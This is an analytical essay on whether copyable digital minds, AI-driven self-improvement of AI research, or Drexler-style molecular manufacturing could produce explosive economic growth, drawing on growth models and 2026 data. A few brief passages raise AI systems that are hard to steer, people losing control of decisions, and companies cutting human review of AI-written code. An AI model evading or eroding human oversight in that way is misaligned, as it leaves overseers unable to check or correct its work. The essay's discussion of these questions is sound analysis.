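If the population stays fixed, A grows exponentially at the rate kL. If that rate is 2% a year, technology doubles every 35 years for as long as the equation holds.

If better technology supports more people, so that L rises in proportion to A, the right-hand side becomes a constant times A². If growth again starts at 2% a year, A doubles in 25 years, then in another 12.5, then in a little over 6, and reaches infinity after 50 years. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), if each cycle of such a feedback loop needs some minimum time and raises A by a fixed proportion, growth eventually becomes exponential instead, though still very fast.

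This equation is too generous because it assumes that new ideas never get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models that drop this assumption. In one standard version,

dA/dt = k · A^(1−h) · L^λ,

where h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate or get in the way of one another's work. With a fixed population, growth now gradually fades. If L rises in proportion to A, there are three possibilities. Growth accelerates towards infinity if λ is greater than h, stays exponential if they are equal, and is slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

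Estimates of λ/h vary widely. Trammell and Korinek cite about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, well below the required value of 1. Another estimate, which allows for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people entered research, is about 3/5. Copies of the best researchers would avoid that fall. The ratio may be about 5 for semiconductors, if the industry owed nothing to advances elsewhere, and it appears to be above 1 for AI software. A research workforce that grew only in step with technology might therefore cause an explosion in computing but not in the rest of the economy.

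Copies that could also do ordinary work would change this result. Their output would pay for more copies, so their number could grow even without technological progress, and it would grow faster as technology improved. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then accelerates towards infinity whatever the values of λ and h, at least until natural resources run short.

If Kremer was right that population growth and new ideas fed each other, people multiplied in roughly this way for most of history, though much more slowly. Coefficient Giving cites some of his evidence, a comparison of five regions that had long been isolated from one another. The regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. That match would occur by chance 1 time in 120, but the regions also differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals available to domesticate.

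The loop between output and population stopped working with the demographic transition, which Coefficient Giving dates to about 1880 in developed countries. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so extra output made them wealthier without increasing their numbers. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites their forecast and notes that the population remains finite. The curve assumed that more output would continue to lead to more births.

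The transition would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since about 1900 instead of accelerating. A one-off change around the Industrial Revolution could also explain it. But if the loop did exist, a new way of turning output into workers should restart it.

### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky illustrates this with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in, and two identical people walk out with the same memories and skills. Each copy costs something, but there is no limit on the number of copies. He thinks much of today's economy is organised around a few people whose time is scarce. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, for example, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could take up physics or computer science.

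His numerical example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit of output a year. It takes 10 units to make one copy. The 100 people also have five ideas a year, which raise output per person by 5%. In the example, the number of ideas rises in proportion to the number of people, and each idea always adds 1%.

In the second year, 110 people each produce 1.05 units, so output is 115.5. That is enough to make 11.55 more copies, and the 110 people have 5.5 ideas. In the third year, about 122 people each produce about 1.11 units, for a total of 135. The table gives output in later years, as well as output if people have ideas but no Duplicator, or a Duplicator but no ideas.

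| Year | Ideas, no copying | Copying, no ideas | Copying and ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 110 | 116 |
| 3 | 110 | 121 | 135 |
| 5 | 122 | 146 | 189 |
| 10 | 155 | 236 | 607 |
| 15 | 198 | 380 | 6,429 |
| 20 | 253 | 612 | 8 billion |

Output grows by 5% a year indefinitely with ideas alone, and by 10% with copying alone. Growth accelerates only when people have both, because each new copy adds ideas and each idea makes the next copy easier to afford. By the tenth year output is growing by 33% a year, and by the twentieth the figures are no longer meaningful.

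The example is unrealistic because the price of a copy is invented, all the output goes into copying with none left for food, and ideas never get harder to find. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns could matter. If ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated for the whole economy (λ = 1 and h = 3), output rises 35-fold by the twentieth year instead of 80-million-fold. Growth still accelerates, but only from about 16% to 29% a year. Diminishing returns would therefore give a society with a Duplicator much more time, though growth in the slower version is still close to explosive from fairly early on.

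Karnofsky thinks the real economy could double every year or even every month until it reached physical limits such as the available energy and matter.

### What digital minds add

Digital minds would share the Duplicator's main advantage, cheap copying. Hanson guessed in 2008 that the first emulation of a human brain might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He gave three reasons why an economy with such workers would grow much faster:

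- Firms could make workers as they needed them, instead of waiting for people to be born, grow up and finish their education. He thought this alone could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The price of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the price of labour would start to fall at the same speed.
- A faster-growing economy would use and develop more computers, and so improve them faster.

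An input whose price keeps falling can keep adding to output, which weakens the earlier objection that a cheap input gives only a one-off gain. In the Cobb-Douglas case, halving the cost of labour every two years, as happened for a long time with computing, would add about 26% a year to output for as long as it lasted. The same fall in manufacturing costs would add about 3.5% a year. If firms needed inputs in fixed proportions, though, even an endless fall could not raise output above 3 times its starting level for labour, or 1.11 times for manufacturing.

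After one copyable mind had been trained, training more would cost almost nothing, whereas a medical school has to teach every student from the beginning. Hanson expected firms to train a few machines intensively and then copy the best. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that a digital person could make hundreds of copies of themselves to try different ways of learning a skill, then copy whichever learned it best.

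Digital minds could also run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than brains, or more slowly to save money. Karnofsky thinks this would help with coordination, because a team that had fallen behind could speed up to catch up. Speed would help less with work that depends on the outside world, since a chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the reaction.

Trammell and Korinek roughly estimate that if software became as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers. That stock has doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at the same rate would multiply it by 64. No human profession has ever grown nearly so fast. The estimate relies on an uncertain figure for the brain's computing power (10^15 operations a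 second) and assumes a very large advance in software.

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI development itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the workforce that builds better AI systems, which then add to it further. This extends Good's old idea, because each machine need not be cleverer than its designers if there are enough machines.

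The Duplicator's copies have one advantage over digital minds, which is that they have hands. Karnofsky thinks this matters little. To multiply, digital people would mainly need more computers, which take raw materials, design work, manufacturing and energy. They could do the design work themselves and direct robots in the mines and factories. That seems plausible, but it makes his argument depend on good robots as well as digital minds. Any work that still required people could also hold growth back. Because of this possibility, Jones and Tonetti expect a slower acceleration, as does Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

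### Would anything else be enough?

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that copyable minds would be enough to speed up growth. Hanson ruled out the alternatives by going through the economy sector by sector. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of activity in rich countries, so improving any one of them could not greatly speed up the whole economy. This argument is convincing for a technology that stays within one sector, but much less so for one that changes several at once, as electricity did. Defenders of nanotechnology make this reply. Hanson's 1998 model also allowed many ordinary technologies together to speed up growth in a way that none could alone.

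The growth equations require something that people can buy more of as output rises and that can replace scarce human labour, but it doesn't have to be software. The Duplicator in Karnofsky's argument makes flesh-and-blood copies of people, so the argument depends on minds being copyable, whether or not they are artificial.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies arguably have some feedback effects, and that growth accelerates by itself only if the feedback is strong enough. Better steel, for example, makes better mining equipment, which supplies more ore for steel. But people still have to run the mines and design the equipment, and the supply of people doesn't grow when steel gets cheaper.

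The most serious alternative to copyable minds is a machine that can build copies of itself. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to replace labour in production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research. If natural resources account for 5% of income, the long-run growth rate would rise more than tenfold. However, to replace labour throughout the economy, these machines would have to negotiate contracts, teach children and manage firms, so they would in effect be digital minds.

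Trammell and Korinek also consider machines that can build more machines but can't do people's other work. Suppose these machines double in number every year and produce consumer goods together with human workers, in a Cobb-Douglas economy where capital's share is one third. Consumption would then grow by about 26% a year without any copyable minds. This is close to explosive growth, and a fully automatic factory might make roughly this rate possible.

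But the result holds only if the Cobb-Douglas formula is almost exactly right, and Trammell and Korinek set the case aside for that reason. Most evidence suggests that machines and workers replace each other less easily than the formula assumes. If so, human labour would still limit growth, and people would have far more machines than they could use. The claim that only minds would be enough therefore depends partly on how easily machines and workers can replace each other, which economists have to measure and which could change as technology does.

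Biology offers two other ways to speed up the loop. One is to make people more inventive, which raises k. In the simplest equation, a tenfold rise in k makes growth ten times faster permanently, without any copying. But that equation also implies that growth should have accelerated as the number of researchers multiplied over the past century, and growth did not accelerate. In the version with λ = 1 and h = 3, a tenfold rise in k eventually leaves technology only about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and growth then returns to its old rate. To keep growth above that rate, enhanced people would have to keep producing still more inventive successors, and human generations are slow.

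The other way is to have more children. If every couple raised eight, and had them at an average age of 25, the population would double every 12 or 13 years. With the economy-wide estimate of λ/h, output would grow by 7–8% a year. That is more than twice the present rate, but only about a quarter of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

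## Would digital minds cause a break, or would society absorb them too?

The argument that copyable minds would cause a break depends on two assumptions. The first is that they could do nearly all the work people do, and the second is that firms and governments would put them to use about as fast as engineers could build them. If either assumption fails, people may adjust to digital minds as they have to other technologies. AI would then be "disruptive but adaptable", as some writers describe nanotechnology and longer lives. Unlike the other candidates, AI is already in wide use, so there is some evidence for testing these assumptions.

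### Work that stays hard to automate

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest step in a long history of automation. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the three found that AI able to do research could raise the growth rate or even cause a singularity. But growth could also stay modest after machines had taken over nearly every task, if the few left were essential and hard to improve. Economists call this a Baumol effect. When machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements matter less. For example, machines have made food so cheap that better tractors now add very little to a rich country's output.

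Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how much a bottleneck of this kind would hold back. Suppose AI does all but a fraction f of tasks at almost no cost, and the people and equipment this frees move to the tasks that are left. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is 0, production needs every task in fixed proportions.

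| Share of tasks AI can't do | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider values of σ below about 1/3 implausible, because estimates for the American economy run from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates are for replacing workers with machines in general, rather than one task with another, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the table suggests that output would rise enormously even if AI left a tenth of all work to people.

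These gains, too, would happen only once. To average 30% a year, a hundredfold gain would have to happen within about 17 years, and an eightfold gain within about eight. Over 40 years, even the hundredfold gain averages about 12% a year.

Most of the gain would also come late. Suppose σ is 1/2 and AI takes over 2% of today's tasks every year. Growth from automation starts at about 4% a year, rises to 8% when AI does half of all tasks, and reaches 40% when it does nine tenths. It speeds up because each task automated near the end removes one of the last bottlenecks. People would have had 45 years to adapt by then, but for most of that time AI might have seemed easy to absorb.

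This makes early economic data hard to interpret. The economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were about to cause an economic singularity, they should already be replacing other inputs easily enough to speed up productivity growth and raise capital's share of income. In a 2021 paper, he ran several such tests and concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems. If growth comes mostly at the end, tests like his might also give only a few years' warning.

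### Nine objections to explosive growth

Several of the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu considered involve bottlenecks. They asked whether each objection would prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all human work.

They thought four of the nine were very unlikely to prevent it: research turning out harder than expected, people insisting on goods and services from other people, earlier inventions not having sped up growth, and physics setting a limit. People still pay to watch human chess players, though computers play better. But even if this preference covered 5–10% of today's tasks, output could still grow more than a thousandfold by their estimates.

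They rated the other five only "unlikely". One is that statistical agencies would fail to record the growth. Another is that AI systems would be too unreliable, or too hard to steer towards their makers' goals, for firms to use without human supervision. A third is that some tasks, perhaps those that need robots, would take decades longer to automate than others.

Scarce land, energy and equipment are a more concrete worry. Sunlight brings the Earth about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only 1–2% of habitable land. An economy that grew by 30% a year and used land in proportion to its output would fill the rest in about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that such limits would allow explosive growth, though possibly only briefly. Factories and power stations also take time to build. China has grown by about 10% a year for long periods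 and 15% in single years, so reaching 30% with AI's help would mean doubling that peak rate.

The remaining objection is that governments would restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last for decades in every important country, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be so large. Their main example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, as most countries already restrict who may practise medicine or law.

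Erdil and Besiroglu thought no single objection was likely to succeed, but that together the objections lowered the odds of explosive growth this century to about even, if AI able to do most or all jobs arrives. They considered any estimate under 20% unreasonably low. They also warned against treating the objections as independent, since several would succeed or fail together. For instance, if AI labour turned out less valuable than the growth models imply, firms would automate more slowly and governments would find it easier to say no.

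Institutions could break even without explosive growth. Suppose AI took over three quarters of all tasks within twenty years and output rose eightfold. Growth would average 11% a year, far below the usual threshold for explosive growth. But within half a working life, most people would have to crowd into the remaining quarter of tasks, and a government that relied on taxing wages might need another source of income.

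### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the most developed case that society will absorb AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and with people in control. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, decisions to use those products, and wider adoption across society. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the economic effects come mostly at the end, so they think their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

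Electricity is their main historical example. It barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them, all of which took experimentation.

Their examples from AI show why organisations are slow to trust it with important decisions. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which couldn't help detect cases that nobody had yet noticed. Self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better software allowed more driving, and more driving supplied better data. This took over two decades, while the game-playing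 program AlphaZero ran a similar loop in a few hours because losing a game of chess does no harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but that this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and a poor guide to use today, but the difference between trying a tool and reorganising work around it is more durable. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar point by listing obstacles between a better model and an automated economy, including court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems. Its author complains that people too often dismiss these with a remark about competitive pressure.

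*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make any claimed limits irrelevant. A sufficiently capable AI might redesign a factory, which electricity could not do. However, it is not obvious how intelligence alone would shorten a five-year medical trial or persuade a legislature to change the law.

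The reply is stronger for AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory without a licence, a customer or a new factory, so the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest there. They and the *AI 2027* team seem to agree that this is where their forecasts diverge. In their joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth from year to year.

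The second reply is about the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to develop over a few decades into systems that can substitute for people in much of what they do. It argues that such a result would hardly be normal, even if it came gradually. This seems right, since the Industrial Revolution was also gradual and still transformed society.

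Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger prediction, that people and organisations will stay in charge of advanced AI and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. If they are right, AI could transform working life without passing the decisions test. But their historical examples can't establish that people will stay in charge, because earlier technologies such as the dynamo couldn't make the factory owner's decisions.

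### AI research in 2026

AI companies have changed how they work much faster than electrified factories did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this claim by the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI system has to use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about how to proceed in AI research with those of its researchers. Claude's were better 50% of the time for models released in 2025 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

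The companies reported these figures themselves, and most measure activity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better models. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

The Next Web reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. This illustrates Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that works like the economists' bottleneck. If writing code took half of all research time and became instant, research would go only twice as fast.

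In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the threshold at which such a loop could sustain itself. The threshold is how much a better model would have to speed up research for AI progress to keep accelerating without adding researchers or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues has three steps. First, a model that scores one point higher makes research more productive, by a percentage nobody has measured directly. Second, the extra research makes algorithms more efficient, so they need less computing to reach a given score. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. Third, more efficient algorithms raise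 the next model's score. Judging from past data, an efficiency improvement of about 15% adds one point.

Progress therefore accelerates by itself if each point of capability makes research at least about 15% more productive, because every gain then leads to another at least as large. Below that threshold, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Starting from no gain, that works out at about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

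A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. At 9%, each point of capability produces a little over half a point more, which in turn produces a smaller gain. One point gained from buying more chips would eventually add up to a little over two. AI could be speeding up its own development considerably without any runaway.

The value may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers in 2026 and got estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. These would imply only 2–4% per point over the same range. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't supply. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

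But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. The published figures don't show that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process became a hundred times more efficient, training overall would become only about twice as efficient, and the other process would limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making software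 run faster, and less with work whose results take a lot of resources to check, such as redesigning the model itself.

Fast progress alone would not show that the loop was sustaining itself. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff, so AI would be improving quickly anyway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop. A loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry can pass the threshold before any single company does.

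The best test would be for a company to randomly assign research teams either its newest model or the previous one, give them the same number of people and chips, and compare how much they improved its algorithms. A gain of more than about 15% for each point of capability, repeated over several generations of models, would be good evidence that the feedback loop was running. Figures on how much companies spend on AI systems that do research would also help, but companies publish almost none.

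### The rest of the economy

Outside AI companies, the effects are much smaller. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Executives should know whether their own firms have changed, though they may be poor forecasters because AI is changing so fast.

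Part of the reason is that the models are still limited. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. For a few occupations, such as data entry, it could do large parts of the job. Newer models handle longer tasks, so this limit is easing. But better models do not remove the need to reorganise firms, which delayed the gains from electricity.

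Slow adoption by firms is therefore weak evidence against a loop inside AI research. The loop requires only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. The rest of the economy depends on broader ones, such as judgement in messy situations where nobody can quickly check the answer. These researchers think an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. It might bring rapid advances in mathematics, software and some kinds of chemistry while hospitals and building sites change slowly.

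Conversely, AI writing most of a laboratory's code is weak evidence that the wider economy is about to change as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about nearly every firm and *AI 2027* right about AI research, at least for some years. Which of them was right about society would then depend on whether the narrow gains spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they could spread if, for example, a narrow system working to improve a benchmark score discovered how to make models that learn new jobs from very few examples.

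### Today's AI under the four tests

Today's AI does not pass the growth test. Explosive growth would raise output by about 120% in three years, while the executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to raise it by 0.8%. Investment in AI has grown very fast, but Hanson's account of growth modes shows that a fast-growing sector can remain a small part of the economy for a long time.

The prediction test is harder to apply because informed people disagree widely about what comes next. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would triple in speed by 2029, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. The forecasts are for different events,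 but planning for both would be difficult. The uncertainty is about future systems, though. The broad shape of society in 2026, with its wages, schools and elected governments, is much what people expected ten years ago.

People are amending their institutions to cope with AI, perhaps too slowly, but have not had to replace them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI governance, evaluation methods and education systems are all struggling to keep up. But ordinary politics can still slow AI down by blocking data centres, at least 20 of which American developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

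On the decisions test, AI research comes closest to a transfer of control. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude's suggestions about what to do next are now better than those of the company's researchers more often than not. Managers can still reject those suggestions, and people still review the code. But human review of the code is the slowest step in the work, so a company racing its rivals has a strong reason to do less of it.

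## Could molecular nanotechnology cause a break by itself?

Molecular nanotechnology is the material technology that people most often name as another possible cause of a singularity. Unlike AI, which is already changing some kinds of work, it does not exist yet. Its advocates propose machines that would build products by putting molecules in exact positions, and that could also build more machines like themselves. This is far more ambitious than most of what is now called nanotechnology, such as the fine particles in sunscreen.

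### Drexler's proposal

In *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler (1986) proposed assemblers, programmable devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. He later called the goal "molecular manufacturing" because other researchers had begun to use "nanotechnology" for all sorts of work. He explained the plan in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, published in Chemical & Engineering News.

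A chemist usually mixes molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random and react wherever they can. In Drexler's method, mechanosynthesis, a machine brings together only the molecules that should react, at the place where the new piece belongs. In one of his examples, a tool carries a small carbon-bearing molecule to the workpiece, where it forms new bonds. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of its bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the last one, leaving the carbon on the workpiece. Drexler calculated that, with suitable molecules, steps like this could run about a million times a second with very few errors.

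A single tool would still be too slow to be of much use. A milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^19 atoms, so a tool that placed a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 million years to assemble that much. Making anything large requires an enormous number of tools, and the only cheap way to get them is to have the tools build more tools.

Drexler therefore planned factories small enough to fit on a desk. The smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry these to larger devices. Those would assemble them into bigger parts, and so on, until the product was large enough to see and hold. Computers would control every movement, and with the right program, the product could be another factory. These factories would contain no living cells and no swarms of roaming robots, though people often associate both with his name.

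He expected the factories to be extremely productive because small machines work fast. An arm a million times shorter covers a millionth of the distance with each stroke, so at the same speed it can make a million times as many strokes a second. A kilogram of tiny arms could then process about a million times as much material as a kilogram of large ones in the same time.

### Forty doublings

Suppose a 1 kg factory can build a copy of itself in a day, and every copy can do the same. After n days there would be 2^n kg of factories. After forty days there would be about 1.1 × 10^12 kg, or just over a billion tonnes. For comparison, the world makes a little under 2 billion tonnes of steel a year.

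Replication might take less than a day. A machine made of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and forty doublings would take about 11 hours.

But this calculation leaves out almost everything else an industry needs. Energy is the easiest of these needs to quantify. The table assumes that building a kilogram of factory takes 20 megajoules, roughly the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel.

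| Day | Total mass of factories | Energy for that day's copying, as a share of world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 tonne | almost nothing |
| 20 | 1,000 tonnes | 0.0006% |
| 30 | 1.1 million tonnes | 0.6% |
| 40 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 650% |

On the 38th day the factories would need more energy than the world uses. They could build solar panels, but a panel takes time to collect the energy used to make it. A very light panel that weighed 1 kg and averaged 40 watts per square metre would take nearly six days, so factories that depended on such panels could not keep doubling every day. A billion tonnes of these panels would also cover a million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt.

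The factories would also need pure chemicals. The last day's copying would use about 550 million tonnes, more than the world's annual production of plastic. If every 10 tonnes of factory needed one person to install, supply and repair it, a billion tonnes would need 100 million people. Landowners and governments would also have to agree, and planning approval for a single warehouse can easily take longer than forty days. Someone would also have to design other things for the factories to make, since a factory that only copies itself isn't much use.

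These limits would slow the growth but need not stop it. If each doubling took a month instead of a day, forty doublings would still take only a little over three years. But the growth of the whole industry depends on whichever input is slowest to arrive, so we can infer little about it from the speed of copying.

### Could anyone build it?

Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, thought that assemblers were physically impossible. He gave two reasons in a 2001 article. To control every atom in a reaction, a machine would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit around the same spot. The fingers would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and could not be released.

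Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that a machine only has to position the molecule, much as a cell's enzymes and ribosomes do, because the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place. Smalley answered that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but only in water, and that no living thing makes a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. A machine that worked without water, he wrote, would need a chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

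Drexler answered that conveyors, rather than water, could bring the molecules together, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

The claim about water was the weaker part of Smalley's case. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Smalley's point about unwanted reactions was better, because only experiments could show how many reactions were reliable, and at the time Drexler had mostly calculations to offer.

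A US government review, the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006), came to a similar conclusion about the evidence. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found them difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. To make large objects, his factories would need very few errors, very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency. The reviewers thought nobody could reliably predict how far engineers would get with any of these. They compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket, published 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit, and to recent studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

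The review recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, reported this under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The headline is accurate, but it makes the review sound more encouraging than it was.

The physicist Richard Jones gave perhaps the most useful criticism in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors or violations of physical law in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, but he pointed out that many vital components were "black boxes" whose workings nobody had designed. Drexler had scaled down ordinary mechanical engineering, but at the nanoscale surfaces stick together strongly and heat keeps everything shaking. Jones expected both problems to be worse than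 advocates thought, especially for machines working at room temperature instead of in a cold vacuum.

He also mentioned a prediction by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing, that someone might plausibly build a working "fabricator" within a decade. He thought this very unlikely, and he was right. In the comments on his post, the physicist Philip Moriarty added that some fifteen years after researchers first moved single atoms, nobody had carried out even one of the mechanosynthetic steps in *Nanosystems*.

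Moriarty's objection has lost much of its force since then. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, then adding a second pair on top of the first. They used a form of scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can detect and move individual atoms.

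A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported that researchers had both added atoms to a chosen site and taken them away, producing a range of carbon and silicon structures that nobody had described before. The paper presents these as the first demonstrations of an emerging ability to control such reactions in three dimensions. Smalley's list of reliable reactions therefore has some entries, though it may still be short.

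Even so, these structures are very far from a factory. They consist of small groups of atoms, whereas one of Drexler's machines might need millions or billions of atoms in the right places, some of them forming moving parts. The microscope that builds them is itself a large instrument made by ordinary methods. Nobody has shown how to get from these structures to a machine that makes its own parts, and the rate of a million steps a second has been calculated but not demonstrated.

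Other researchers follow biology more closely. They can fold strands of DNA into boxes, hinges and simple moving arms. The National Academy of Sciences describes a protein motor that stopped turning when researchers added zinc and started again when they removed it. Huge numbers of such devices can assemble themselves in a liquid. Drexler thought that these soft machines might help to build the first hard ones, but Richard Jones noted that nobody knew how to get from one to the other. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones suggests that nanotechnology could bring great benefits without Drexler's design. That would probably mean better medicines, batteries and computers rather than desktop factories.

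### Cheap machines and scarce people

Hanson objects that manufacturing is too small a part of a rich economy to matter much, even if the factories work perfectly. Defenders of nanotechnology answer that, besides today's manufactured goods, the factories could supply the materials and equipment for houses, roads, power stations and hospitals, which would make nearly all physical capital cheap.

This reply is good but incomplete. Capital of all kinds earns about a third of income. If it became free, output would rise by half in an economy that used its inputs in fixed proportions. If it became a thousand times cheaper, output would rise tenfold under the Cobb-Douglas formula. Both figures are somewhat too high, because that third includes income from land and patents, which no factory can make. A tenfold rise within a decade would mean growth of about 26% a year, which is close to explosive,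 but growth would then fall back towards its old rate.

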